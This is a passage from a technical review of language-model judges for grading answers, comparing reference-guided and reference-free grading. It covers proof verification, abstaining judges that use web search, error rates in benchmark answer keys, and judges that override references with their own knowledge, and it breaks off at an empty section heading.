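Early judges trained for mathematics usually output only a score. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained judges to write a check of the solution before answering "Yes" or "No" to whether it was correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separately written checks so that one faulty check has little effect.

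In one of their examples, Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He pays $10 a month for Netflix, and Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The candidate solution missed the word "each", charged him $8 for the pair, and concluded that he saves $42. The pair costs $16, so he saves $34. A judge that gave only a score rated this solution 0.999 out of 1. The judge that reasoned before scoring worked out the correct price and gave it 0.0015.

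The researchers then had Gemini 1.0 Pro write several solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and used a trained judge to choose among them. The share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. The judge, built on the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, had no references while grading, but its training used them. A model wrote the example checks for that training. It was given a correct solution to each problem because checks written without one were often poor, and the researchers kept only the checks with correct verdicts.

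Using the probability of a verdict also avoids a weakness of written ratings. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *REFERENCE-FREE RATING OF LLM RESPONSES VIA LATENT INFORMATION*, asked 12 judges to rate the same responses ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave the response that GPT-4 preferred a higher rating in 50.1% of pairs and gave both responses the same rating in another 42.5%. One of the remedies they tested weights each possible rating by its probability, so a judge that puts 60% on an 8 and 40% on a 9 gives 8.4. The remedies raised average accuracy on pairs by up to five points. These are ratings of general quality, so they don't show how well the judges detect wrong answers.

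Reinforcement learning later produced judges that reason for much longer. *Heimdall* (2025) trained one on competition problems and found that it could also check proofs, which it had not been trained on. Proofs are a natural test for reference-free grading because they have no final answer to look up, and a correct proof may take a different route from the reference. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests judges on university-level proofs, instructed its human graders to assess whether a proof was sound and to ignore how closely it resembled a reference solution.

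Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, had six models grade proofs of Olympiad-level problems without references, and compared their verdicts with expert grades. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13.3 percentage points more often on average than the larger models. (The researchers call this error a false negative, because they treat the judge as a detector of flaws.) The two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Sometimes the judge repeated a flawed step and approved it, or supplied a missing argument without detecting that the proof lacked it.

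The wording of the prompt made a large difference. A strict step-by-step prompt led judges to reject many correct proofs and cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27%. The researchers got better results by combining 12 calls to the same model, using eight prompts, and accepting a proof if at least eight calls approved it. One prompt they found while searching for this combination tells the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. On one set of proofs, the combination raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2%. The search for these prompts relied on proofs that experts had already graded.

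*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures. Each judge read a theorem and the numbered steps of a proof, without a reference, and labeled every step. The table gives balanced accuracy on whole proofs, in percent. Hard2Verify is a set of difficult proofs, and IMO-GradingBench has about 1,000 human-graded proofs of 30 Olympiad problems.

| Judge | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
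|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to check proofs | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 37.1 | 53.8 |

These are strong results for proofs at this level, but the errors still matter. Only about 30% of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench are fully correct. If a judge with a balanced accuracy of 85.4% accepted incorrect proofs at the same rate as it rejected correct ones, about 29% of the proofs it accepted would be wrong.

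Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also found that checking and solving are partly separate skills. Training Qwen3-4B to solve problems raised its solve accuracy from 30.0% to 47.5% but did not make it better at checking proofs. Training it on about 10,000 proofs with a label on every step did improve its checking. The labels came from Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs mechanically, so part of this judge's skill also comes from an outside source of ground truth.

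A reference still makes proof grading cheaper. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that cheap judges matched the best ones in accuracy when given a reference solution, but trailed them by about 10% without one.

Choosing between two proofs may be easier than ruling on a single one. Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026), in *TCS-BENCH*, ran a proof-writing system on 300 theorems from computer science papers, once with Gemini 3.1 Pro and once with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The two runs proved 162 and 165 theorems, and 217 between them. To choose between the proofs, one model critiqued the other's proof eight times without a reference. If at most half of the critiques approved that proof, the system submitted the critic's own proof instead. It ended up with 213 correct proofs. Both runs had proved 110 of the theorems, so the choice mattered for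 only 107, and the system chose correctly for 103 of them. (A separate grader that sees the published proof decided which proofs were correct, and it agrees with experts more than 90% of the time.)

The critic had to be a different model because, as Paparas and colleagues observed, models judge their own proofs poorly. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so asking it again would rarely have produced a rejection. This fits Lu and colleagues' results. But *QEDBENCH* found negligible favoritism within model families after adjusting for the quality of each proof and the strictness of each judge. The studies used different tasks and measures, so it isn't clear how widely the problem extends beyond models grading their own work.

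### Judges that search for evidence or abstain

Badshah and colleagues built a judge that can look up facts it never learned and withhold a verdict if the search doesn't help.

In the first mode, the judge sees the question and the candidate answer and replies "True" or "False". The researchers calculate its uncertainty U from p, its probability of replying "True":

U = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

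With natural logarithms, U is 0 if the judge is certain and about 0.69 if it is evenly split. At p = 0.95 it is about 0.20, and at p = 0.6 it is about 0.67. If U is no higher than a threshold t₁, the verdict stands.

Otherwise the system moves to the second mode, in which it searches the web for the original question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the same judge again. If the new uncertainty is no higher than a second threshold, t₂, the system accepts the new verdict. If it is higher, the judge abstains and leaves the answer for a person to grade. In the *SpongeBob* example, the first search result named Johnny Depp, and the judge then rejected Steve Carell.

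To set the thresholds, the user chooses the highest error rate they will accept in the judge's verdicts, such as 20%. The researchers then run both modes on a sample of answers already labeled correct or incorrect. For every possible pair of thresholds, they count how many verdicts the judge would give and how many of those would be wrong. From these counts they calculate an upper limit on the true error rate with the Clopper–Pearson method, which accounts for chance variation in the sample.

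Suppose one pair of thresholds gives 500 verdicts, of which 80 are wrong. The observed error rate is 16%, and the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 19%, so the pair qualifies. Another pair gives 50 verdicts, of which 8 are wrong. Its observed error rate is also 16%, but its upper limit is about 27%, so it does not qualify. The researchers choose the qualifying pair with the fewest abstentions.

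For any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, the method guarantees that

Pr(true error rate ≤ upper limit) ≥ 0.95

The error rate counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, but not answers on which the judge abstains. The guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the labeled ones.

The researchers search a large number of pairs and keep the best, which raises the chance that the chosen pair qualified by luck. They also tested a stricter calculation that corrects for the search. The table shows the share of answers that received a verdict when the target error rate was 20%, with Qwen3-8B both answering the questions and judging the answers.

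| Question set | First mode only | Both modes | Both modes, strict calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

In practice, the simpler calculation kept average error rates within the target for every judge and question set. But judges give far fewer verdicts when the user needs fewer errors. With a target of 5%, the same judge gave verdicts on 12% of TriviaQA answers and almost none in the other three sets.

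Badshah and colleagues credit the improvement to the retrieved evidence, and search results did raise the judge's accuracy on HotpotQA from 58% to 76% before any abstentions. Asking the judge whether its first verdict was right raised the share of HotpotQA answers with a verdict only from 5% to 7%. But using the second prompt with the search results left blank raised it to 57%, compared with 74% when they were included, so much of the increase seems to come from the change of prompt. One possible explanation is that a judge with no search results tends to reject answers, which would often be the correct verdict on hard questions.

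The judge grades answers without a reference, but setting its thresholds requires labeled answers. In the main experiments, another model produced these labels by comparing answers with the benchmarks' reference answers. The error rate that the system controls is therefore how often it disagrees with a reference-guided judge, whose mistakes are treated as correct labels.

A new judge, a new answering model or a different type of question also requires new labels. Changes on the web seem to matter less. When the researchers repeated the searches about three months later, many of the pages were different, but the old thresholds still kept errors below the target.

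The method can work with fairly few labels. The main experiments used 1,000 labeled answers for each question set. At the 20% target, the judge gave verdicts on 74% of HotpotQA answers with 1,000 labels and 55% with 200. An evaluator could therefore collect references for a few hundred questions and have the judge grade many others of the same kind without them.

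## The view that references are themselves unreliable

Most of the experiments described so far treat the reference as correct. Badshah and colleagues set their judge's thresholds using labels from benchmark references, and in several tests of reference-guided judges the human graders used the same answer key as the judge. If the references are faulty, the case for using them is weaker than these results suggest. Critics point out that a reference can be wrong, leave out correct answers or be just one of many acceptable outputs, and that a judge may not follow it. The researchers who document these faults mostly still use references, but they object to treating agreement with a reference as proof that an answer is correct.

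### Wrong references

Krumdick and colleagues checked the references for the 40 MT-Bench questions in their experiment before using them, and found that 15 were incorrect or inconsistent. They call a reference inconsistent if its final answer is right but its reasoning is invalid. GPT-4 had written these references, and MT-Bench gives them to the judge by default, so people who ran the benchmark as published were grading some answers against flawed references. The rate applies to one model from 2023 and includes some references with a correct final answer, so it doesn't show how often human experts make such mistakes.

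The researchers also measured how much damage a wrong reference does. People edited the expert-written references so that the style stayed the same but the final answer changed. The table adds these references, and references taken from other questions, to the earlier comparison on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly:

| Reference given to the judge | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
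| GPT-4o's answer, confirmed correct by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

With a wrong reference, the judges accepted few wrong answers but rejected many correct ones. A judge that followed such a reference exactly would reject almost everything and have a kappa of about 0, so their kappa of 0.21 means they sometimes departed from it. A reference from a different question did no harm, presumably because it was too obviously irrelevant to mislead them. A reference solution that is sound except for one slip is more dangerous, and experts are likely to make that kind of mistake.

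Even a low error rate matters more as models improve. Suppose a share w of the references are wrong, a model answers a share s of the questions correctly, and the judge accepts an answer only if it matches the reference. If the model never happens to repeat a reference's mistake, then

share of rejections that are mistaken = ws / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s))

If 3% of references are wrong, the judge rejects about 32% of answers from a model that answers 70% of questions correctly, and only 7% of those rejections are mistaken. For a model that answers 97% correctly, the judge rejects about 6% of answers, and about half of those rejections reflect errors in the benchmark rather than in the model's answers.

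### Errors in published benchmarks

The hardest benchmarks have the highest error rates. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June update, which followed a human review, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. The count doesn't separate faulty answers from faulty questions. FrontierMath uses a program to compare answers, so there was no judge that might have noticed a wrong reference answer. Benchmarks that test code by running it also contain errors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in one such benchmark,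 SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. It verified 668, revised and then verified another 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. After the review, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong. If the whole rise came from those questions, they would make up roughly a quarter of the set.

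References that a program generates can be wrong too. RuleArena Tax asks models to work out a tax bill from written instructions, one of which is that a certain line can't go below zero. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found that the program that calculated the reference answers left out this rule. Restoring it changed 27 of the 300 answers, so a model could lose up to 9% of its marks for following the instructions.

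Older and easier question sets have more reliable references. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports that one researcher looked up 100 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA and found that three references were wrong. The model under test had been marked wrong on all three, as expected from the formula above.

Checking every question takes a lot of work, so many audits check only those where models disagree with the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December study of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions and examined 69 on which the models shared an answer that differed from the key. The key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and the models'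 answer was right in 61. The wrong keys make up at least 1.2% of all the questions, and the true share could be higher because this method can't detect a wrong key that the models agree with.

Agreement among models is not always such good evidence that a key is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited cybersecurity benchmarks and flagged questions where at least half the models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. The researchers checked about 1,000 flagged questions and found that the key was wrong in 24% and right in 65%, with most of the rest uncertain. Changing the key to the models' answer in all of these questions would have introduced more errors than it removed.

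*From Small to Large* (2026) added a second check to its audit of medical questions. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, chose its own answer to each of 612 questions and then rated the answer key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, checked every question the auditor flagged, and a flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. Of the 136 flags, 125 stood, or 20% of the questions. But 552 of the 612 questions were chosen because the leading models disagreed on them or all 12 models missed them, so the rate for medical questions in general must be lower. No doctor took part in the audit, and both the auditor and the second reviewer could make the same mistakes as the models they were helping to grade.

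Removing those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but hardly changed the ranking, except that two DeepSeek models that had been tied at 86.83% ended up 0.3 points apart. If wrong keys lower every model's score by about the same amount, they don't change which model comes out ahead. They matter more to anyone who wants to know whether a model is good enough to use, or whether a benchmark is close to its ceiling.

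Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, developed a way to find wrong labels from the pattern of scores alone. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, models the chance that a test-taker of ability θ gets a particular question right. In the four-parameter version, this is

P(θ) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, c and d are the lowest and highest chances of success, and a is how steeply the chance rises with ability. Stronger models should match a correct label more often, so the curve rises, and a wrong label less often, so the curve falls. Land and Bikel's indicator measures which pattern fits the scores better. They applied it to 114 models on seven benchmarks, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels were wrong. The method assumes that stronger models are more often right, so it would miss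 a mistake that the strongest models share.

They also found that benchmark authors often build new benchmarks from old ones and copy the wrong labels along with the questions, so the errors remain in the new benchmarks even after the original is corrected. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) similarly used statistical signals to direct experts to suspicious questions in nine benchmarks. Up to 84% of the selected questions had a real problem.

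Supporters of references can reply that these audits are a reason to maintain references, since anyone who finds a wrong one can correct it for every later evaluation. A reference-free judge's mistakes are harder to find and can recur on every new question. A rough calculation also favors references. If a fraction w of the references are wrong, a judge that follows them exactly rejects about that fraction of correct answers, and it accepts wrong answers only if they repeat a reference's mistake. If such repeats are rare, its balanced accuracy is about 1 − w/2. This is 0.985 when 3% of references are wrong and 0.875 when 25% are wrong, which is still slightly above what the best judges in *LeanPRM* achieved on proofs without a reference. The tasks are different, and common misconceptions would lower the figure. But at least on questions with one correct answer, a large share of references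 would have to be wrong before a judge did better without them.

### References that leave out correct answers

A reference can be correct and still lead a judge to reject a correct answer. For example, if the reference is "secularism" but the question also allows "separationism", a judge that only compares answers with the reference will reject "separationism". *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* examined 624 answers that people had labeled as correct or incorrect. A judge that saw only the references accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the list of references was incomplete.

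The researchers then tested several ways of grading on new answers from the EVOUNA collection. This time the human graders saw only the question and the answer and looked up the facts themselves, which avoids the shared-key problem in many of the earlier experiments. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA are correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct are wrong. A match with a reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

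Some references were complete when written but have since gone out of date, which more careful writing could not have prevented. In one of the paper's examples, a judge scored a correct answer 0 because the references were outdated.

Errors that all go in one direction can also distort decisions that depend on the grades. Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two methods better estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), where lower is better. For one correct answer in the study, the first method's estimate was 0.72 and the second's was 1.00. With the true label, the scores are 0.08 and 0, so the second method is better. Exact matching marked the answer wrong because its wording differed from the reference, which changed the scores to 0.52 and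 1.00 and made the first method look much better.

The same thing happened with a larger set of answers. Among 141 held-out answers, exact matching rejected 42% of the correct ones and accepted none of the wrong ones, so its errors always favored the less confident method. The methods it selected scored 0.239 better than the model's raw confidence under exact matching, but 0.103 worse when people graded the answers. In a repeat on new questions, the loss shrank to 0.017, which could be due to chance. A language-model judge that accepts paraphrases would make fewer of these errors, but the 66 rejections against 5 acceptances show that it also errs toward rejection.

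An obvious remedy is to list more acceptable answers. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) built tests of what models know about the English and Kiswahili that children learn in their first years of school. Their judges may accept differences in spacing, hyphens and capital letters but not synonyms, so every acceptable synonym has to be on the list. During development, the researchers noticed that many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which the list didn't include. A native speaker of Kiswahili later edited 10 questions, mainly to add valid answers missed by the model that wrote the questions.

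A longer list of acceptable answers helps but doesn't remove the bias. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave their judge the reference and its known aliases. In a sample of answers, the judge's verdicts matched researcher-checked labels 93% of the time, and most of its errors were still rejections of correct answers. In the TriviaQA check, 5 of the 100 questions had a correct reference that left out other acceptable answers.

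The other remedy is to trust the references when an answer matches one, and to investigate further when it doesn't. FactForm, the method proposed in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, accepts any answer that matches a reference unless it contains a serious factual error. If there is no match, the judge consults a short note based on Wikipedia. The system writes this note from the question alone, so a wrong candidate answer can't influence the search. The table compares FactForm with the best of the judges that were given only references. Error is the average distance between the judge's score and the correct score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

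| Method | Error on wrong answers | Error on correct answers | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| References only | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm rejects far fewer correct answers but accepts more wrong ones. Reference-guided and reference-free grading show the same trade-off in general, since Chandak and colleagues found that judges without a reference mostly err by accepting wrong answers. Which error is worse depends on the use. An evaluator comparing strong models on trivia would probably prefer FactForm, while someone checking medical advice might prefer the judge that rejects too many answers.

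### One acceptable output among many

For open-ended tasks, no list of references could cover every good answer. In the news-summary experiment by Kumar and colleagues, adding a correct reference summary to the original article made the judge worse, mostly by lowering precision, the share of flagged sentences that really contain an error. Precision was 0.544 with neither the article nor the reference, 0.739 with the article alone, and 0.579 with both, so adding the reference erased 82% of the gain from the article. The judge did find more of the real errors with the reference, 93% compared with 84%, but it did so by flagging most of the sentences it read.

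For example, suppose an article reports that a factory fire injured two workers and started in a paint store. The reference summary mentions the injuries, and the candidate summary mentions the paint store. A judge that compares the two summaries flags the paint store as unsupported because the reference doesn't mention it, even though the article does. Kumar and colleagues suggest that judges compare the summaries instead of checking the article because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one for the relevant passage, but they didn't test this explanation.

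They had predicted that the reference would be less useful than the article and would undo some of the article's benefit. Two further runs with the reference and the article together gave almost the same balanced accuracy. But the result comes from one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one set of summaries. All three authors work at a company, Hosho. They recorded their predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote them.

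The same researchers got the opposite result on the single-answer questions in HaluEval, where the reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. A passage containing the relevant facts raised it only to 0.852. Providing both the passage and the reference raised it by about 0.05 over the passage alone.

Part of this advantage arises because HaluEval's correct answers repeat the reference, which makes them easy to recognize. The judge wrongly rejected only 4% of them when it had the reference, compared with 15% when it had the passage. The difference was much smaller for false answers, of which the judge caught 88% with the reference and 85% with the passage. About three quarters of the reference's lead over the passage therefore comes from the correct answers. The lead would probably be smaller in practice, where correct answers are worded in many ways.

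References can still be useful when several answers are acceptable. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* found that cheap judges with a reference solution graded proofs about as well as the best judges, even though a theorem can have many valid proofs. A reference proof can help a judge understand the problem and spot a false step, even if the candidate proof takes another route. The trouble in the summary experiment came from treating anything missing from the reference as an error. Clearer instructions might prevent some of that, as might a rubric, which doesn't require the answer to resemble an example.

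### Judges that don't follow the reference

A perfect reference is of little use if the judge doesn't use it to grade. *Judging Against the Reference* tests for this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For the question of who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaces him with a person who is the answer to a different question, here Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer, here another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann.

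For every question, the researchers had a model write one candidate answer that agrees with the original reference and one that agrees with the swapped reference. Each judge then graded all four combinations. The instructions tell it to grade by the reference, so these are the verdicts it should give:

| Reference | Candidate answer | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct |
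| Buffon | Joyce John II | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Buffon | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Joyce John II | Correct |

The first two rows give the judge's accuracy with original references, and the last two give its accuracy with swapped references. The measure of interest is the gap:

gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A judge that only compares the two texts would have a gap of zero, because the comparison is equally easy in all four rows. The researchers tested 13 judges on four sets of questions and kept only swaps that none of the judges believed. The table shows percentages for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. The last two columns break down the accuracy with swapped references.

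| Judge | Original references | Swapped references | Rejected the original answer | Accepted the swapped answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 85.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 42.1 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 91.8 | 98.8 |

With swapped references, GPT-4o rejected most answers of both kinds. It behaved as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and what it had learned in training, which no answer can do after a random swap. Llama 3.3 70B more often relied only on its training, accepting the original answer 58% of the time although the reference contradicted it. GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference. Most judges did worst on SciQ, and plausible swaps reduced accuracy less than random ones. Even with plausible swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 99.1% to 77.1%.

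Prompting helped only a little. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference and disregard its own knowledge cut the gap for random swaps on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step widened the gap to 66.2. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned an expected verdict into an unexpected one, and in all of them the judge had overridden the reference with its own knowledge. In one, both the reference and the candidate answer named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge identified Shere Khan as the correct answer and marked the candidate incorrect.

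To check that a conflict with the judge's knowledge was the cause, the researchers also tried using the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. They asked each judge the questions and kept those where its answer differed from the original reference. For example, GPT-4o gave "secularism" as the word for the separation of church and state, but the original reference was "separationism". On these questions the gap nearly vanished, because the swapped reference and the judge's own answer led to the same verdict. The judges could therefore do the task when the reference did not conflict with their knowledge.

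However, on questions the judge gets wrong, the original reference contradicts the judge's belief. If judges always preferred their own beliefs, they would have done worse with the original references than with the swapped ones, and the gap would have been negative. Judges probably hold their beliefs less firmly on these questions, so they follow the reference more readily. Other results in the paper support this explanation. The gap was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, and larger when the swapped name was famous and the judge knew a lot about it.

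The researchers regard every departure from the reference as a failure, since the judge's instructions are to grade by the reference. This makes sense if the reference is newer than the judge's training data, or if a test deliberately uses invented facts. But in the *Jungle Book* case the judge was right about the book. If the purpose of grading is to find out whether answers are true, overruling a wrong reference is what an evaluator would want, and Krumdick and colleagues saw judges do this successfully with some of their deliberately wrong references. (More often, a judge that accepted an answer against a wrong reference had simply made a mistake, such as claiming that the two agreed.)

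Overruling the reference helps on balance only if the judge is right more often than the reference when the two disagree. In the audits, when models shared an answer that conflicted with the key, the key was wrong in 91% of the MMLU cases and 24% of the cybersecurity cases. A judge that overruled the key in these cases would have improved the grading on MMLU and made it worse on the cybersecurity set.

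Judges also seem to overrule references least when it would help most. Real mistakes in answer keys are usually plausible, more like Jens Lehmann than Joyce John II. With plausible swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o rejected the true answer 94% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, the judge in the table that followed references least, rejected it 64% of the time. GPT-5 follows references so closely that it avoids the problem of ignoring good ones, but it also passes on nearly every mistake in a bad one.

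## Whether stronger judges still need the reference

Many of the experiments that favor references used judges that newer models have overtaken. For example, Krumdick and colleagues found that a 7B judge with an expert reference beat GPT-4o without one, but GPT-4o dates from 2024. If judges need references mainly because they can't solve the questions, the gap between grading with and without a reference should close as models get better at solving them.

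How far the gap closes should depend on where the answer comes from. The answer to a competition problem or logic puzzle is derivable, because the problem contains everything needed to solve it. Other answers are recorded in a document or database, such as the number of overdue invoices in a company's accounts. A better solver should grade derivable answers more accurately. But if the judge has never seen the record, Kumar and colleagues' information argument applies, and more reasoning won't supply the missing information. Well-known facts fall in between, because they are recorded but a model may have learned them in training.

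### Competition problems and logic puzzles in 2024

In 2024, judges often misgraded even derivable answers. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley et al., 2024) tested whether a model that struggles to answer hard questions also struggles to grade answers to them. Every LiveBench question has an answer that a program can check, which provides ground truth for the grades. GPT-4-turbo graded its own answers and those of Claude 3 Opus without references, under instructions to consider only correctness.

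In the table, AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions and SMC is a British one. In a Zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues about a row of people, such as who stands to the right of whom, to work out a detail such as one person's hobby. All figures are percentages.

| Questions | Answers from | True accuracy | Accuracy reported by the judge | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | GPT-4-turbo | 54 | 64 | 38 |
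| AMC | Claude 3 Opus | 56 | 43 | 39 |
| AIME | GPT-4-turbo | 14 | 36 | 21 |
| AIME | Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 17 | 10 |
| SMC | GPT-4-turbo | 71 | 59 | 35 |
| SMC | Claude 3 Opus | 59 | 53 | 29 |
| Zebra puzzles | GPT-4-turbo | 38 | 68 | 42 |
| Zebra puzzles | Claude 3 Opus | 34 | 52 | 46 |

The lower error rates on AIME are misleading because nearly all the answers were wrong. A judge that rejected every answer would have been wrong 14% and 7% of the time, while GPT-4-turbo was wrong 21% and 10% of the time. Rejecting every answer would also have produced fewer errors on the zebra puzzles. The figures imply that GPT-4-turbo accepted about 58% of its own wrong answers to the puzzles and rejected about 16% of its correct ones.

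White and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. The question sets were small (the SMC percentages are consistent with a set of only 17 questions), and a prompt written for hard mathematics might have helped. They also expected exceptions for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench*, a larger test based on a similar idea. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This gave them 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so style reveals little about which answer is correct. The judge compares each pair in both orders. It passes a pair if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time.

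GPT-4o passed 50.9% of the pairs with a simple prompt, and 56.6% when the prompt told it to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues describe this as only slightly better than guessing, which slightly understates the result, because a judge that guessed at random for each order of the two answers would pass only 25%. GPT-4o was also judging its own answers, but it did no better on a second set of pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passing 53.9%.

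The researchers then had the models answer the questions themselves. GPT-4o got 54.6% right, close to its 56.6% as a judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% as a solver and 64.3% as a judge. The two scores were further apart within individual subjects. All four models in this comparison were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, and worse at judging code than at writing it. If overall judging accuracy stays this close to solving accuracy, a model that can solve nearly all the questions should be able to judge nearly all the pairs correctly.

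### Reasoning models on the same pairs

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) reran JudgeBench in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with 15 judges, most of them newer. The table compares one of these, GPT-6 Astra, with two models that Tan and colleagues tested. OpenAI's o3-mini was an early reasoning model, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

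| Subject | GPT-4o | o3-mini, high effort | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 50.7 | 67.5 | 90.9 |
| Reasoning | 54.1 | 89.8 | 95.9 |
| Mathematics | 75.0 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| Coding | 59.5 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| All pairs | 56.6 | 80.9 | 93.1 |

The last column isn't strictly comparable. Li and colleagues counted a few of the knowledge questions as mathematics, and they scored each pair in one order, so guessing would get 50%. But reversing the order changed GPT-6 Astra's verdict on only 0.9% of pairs, so it would pass at least 92% under the stricter rule. The share of pairs that the judge fails has fallen from 43% with GPT-4o to less than 8%.

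Other recent models score about as well. GPT-5.6 Sol also reached 93.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 88.9%. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) measured 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. The pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been harder for every 2024 model tested, but GPT-6 Astra scored 94.7% on the 170 of them that Li and colleagues held out for testing.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmark rather than the judges. A member of Li and colleagues' team checked the 24 original pairs that GPT-6 Astra had apparently got wrong, without knowing which answer the benchmark counted as correct, and an author settled the doubtful cases. They confirmed five of the mistakes, agreed with GPT-6 Astra on two pairs, and reached no clear decision on 17, in at least some cases because both answers were acceptable. An expert reference could therefore add very little to the best judges'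 scores on these pairs.

Reasoning seems to account for much of the improvement. Subramanian found that GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% without reasoning and 93.1% with it. Qwen3.5-4B, a far smaller model, went from 65.6% to 84.0% with reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.6 without it.

Li and colleagues mainly study Jev, a commercial judge that writes no text and returns only a probability for each possible verdict. Its results show where reasoning matters. Jev came within about a point of GPT-6 Astra at deciding whether supplied evidence supports an answer. Both also judged nearly every pair of programs correctly when one had a visible bug. But Jev trailed by 21 points on competition programs, where the judge has to trace what the code does, and by 28 points on logic puzzles.

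Knowledge was o3-mini's weakest subject. It failed about two-thirds as many knowledge pairs as GPT-4o, half as many mathematics pairs, less than a quarter as many reasoning pairs, and no coding pairs. This would make sense if some knowledge questions depend on facts that a model either learned or didn't. GPT-6 Astra presumably knows more of these facts, which would explain why it does much better than o3-mini on the knowledge pairs.

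### How far the gap has closed

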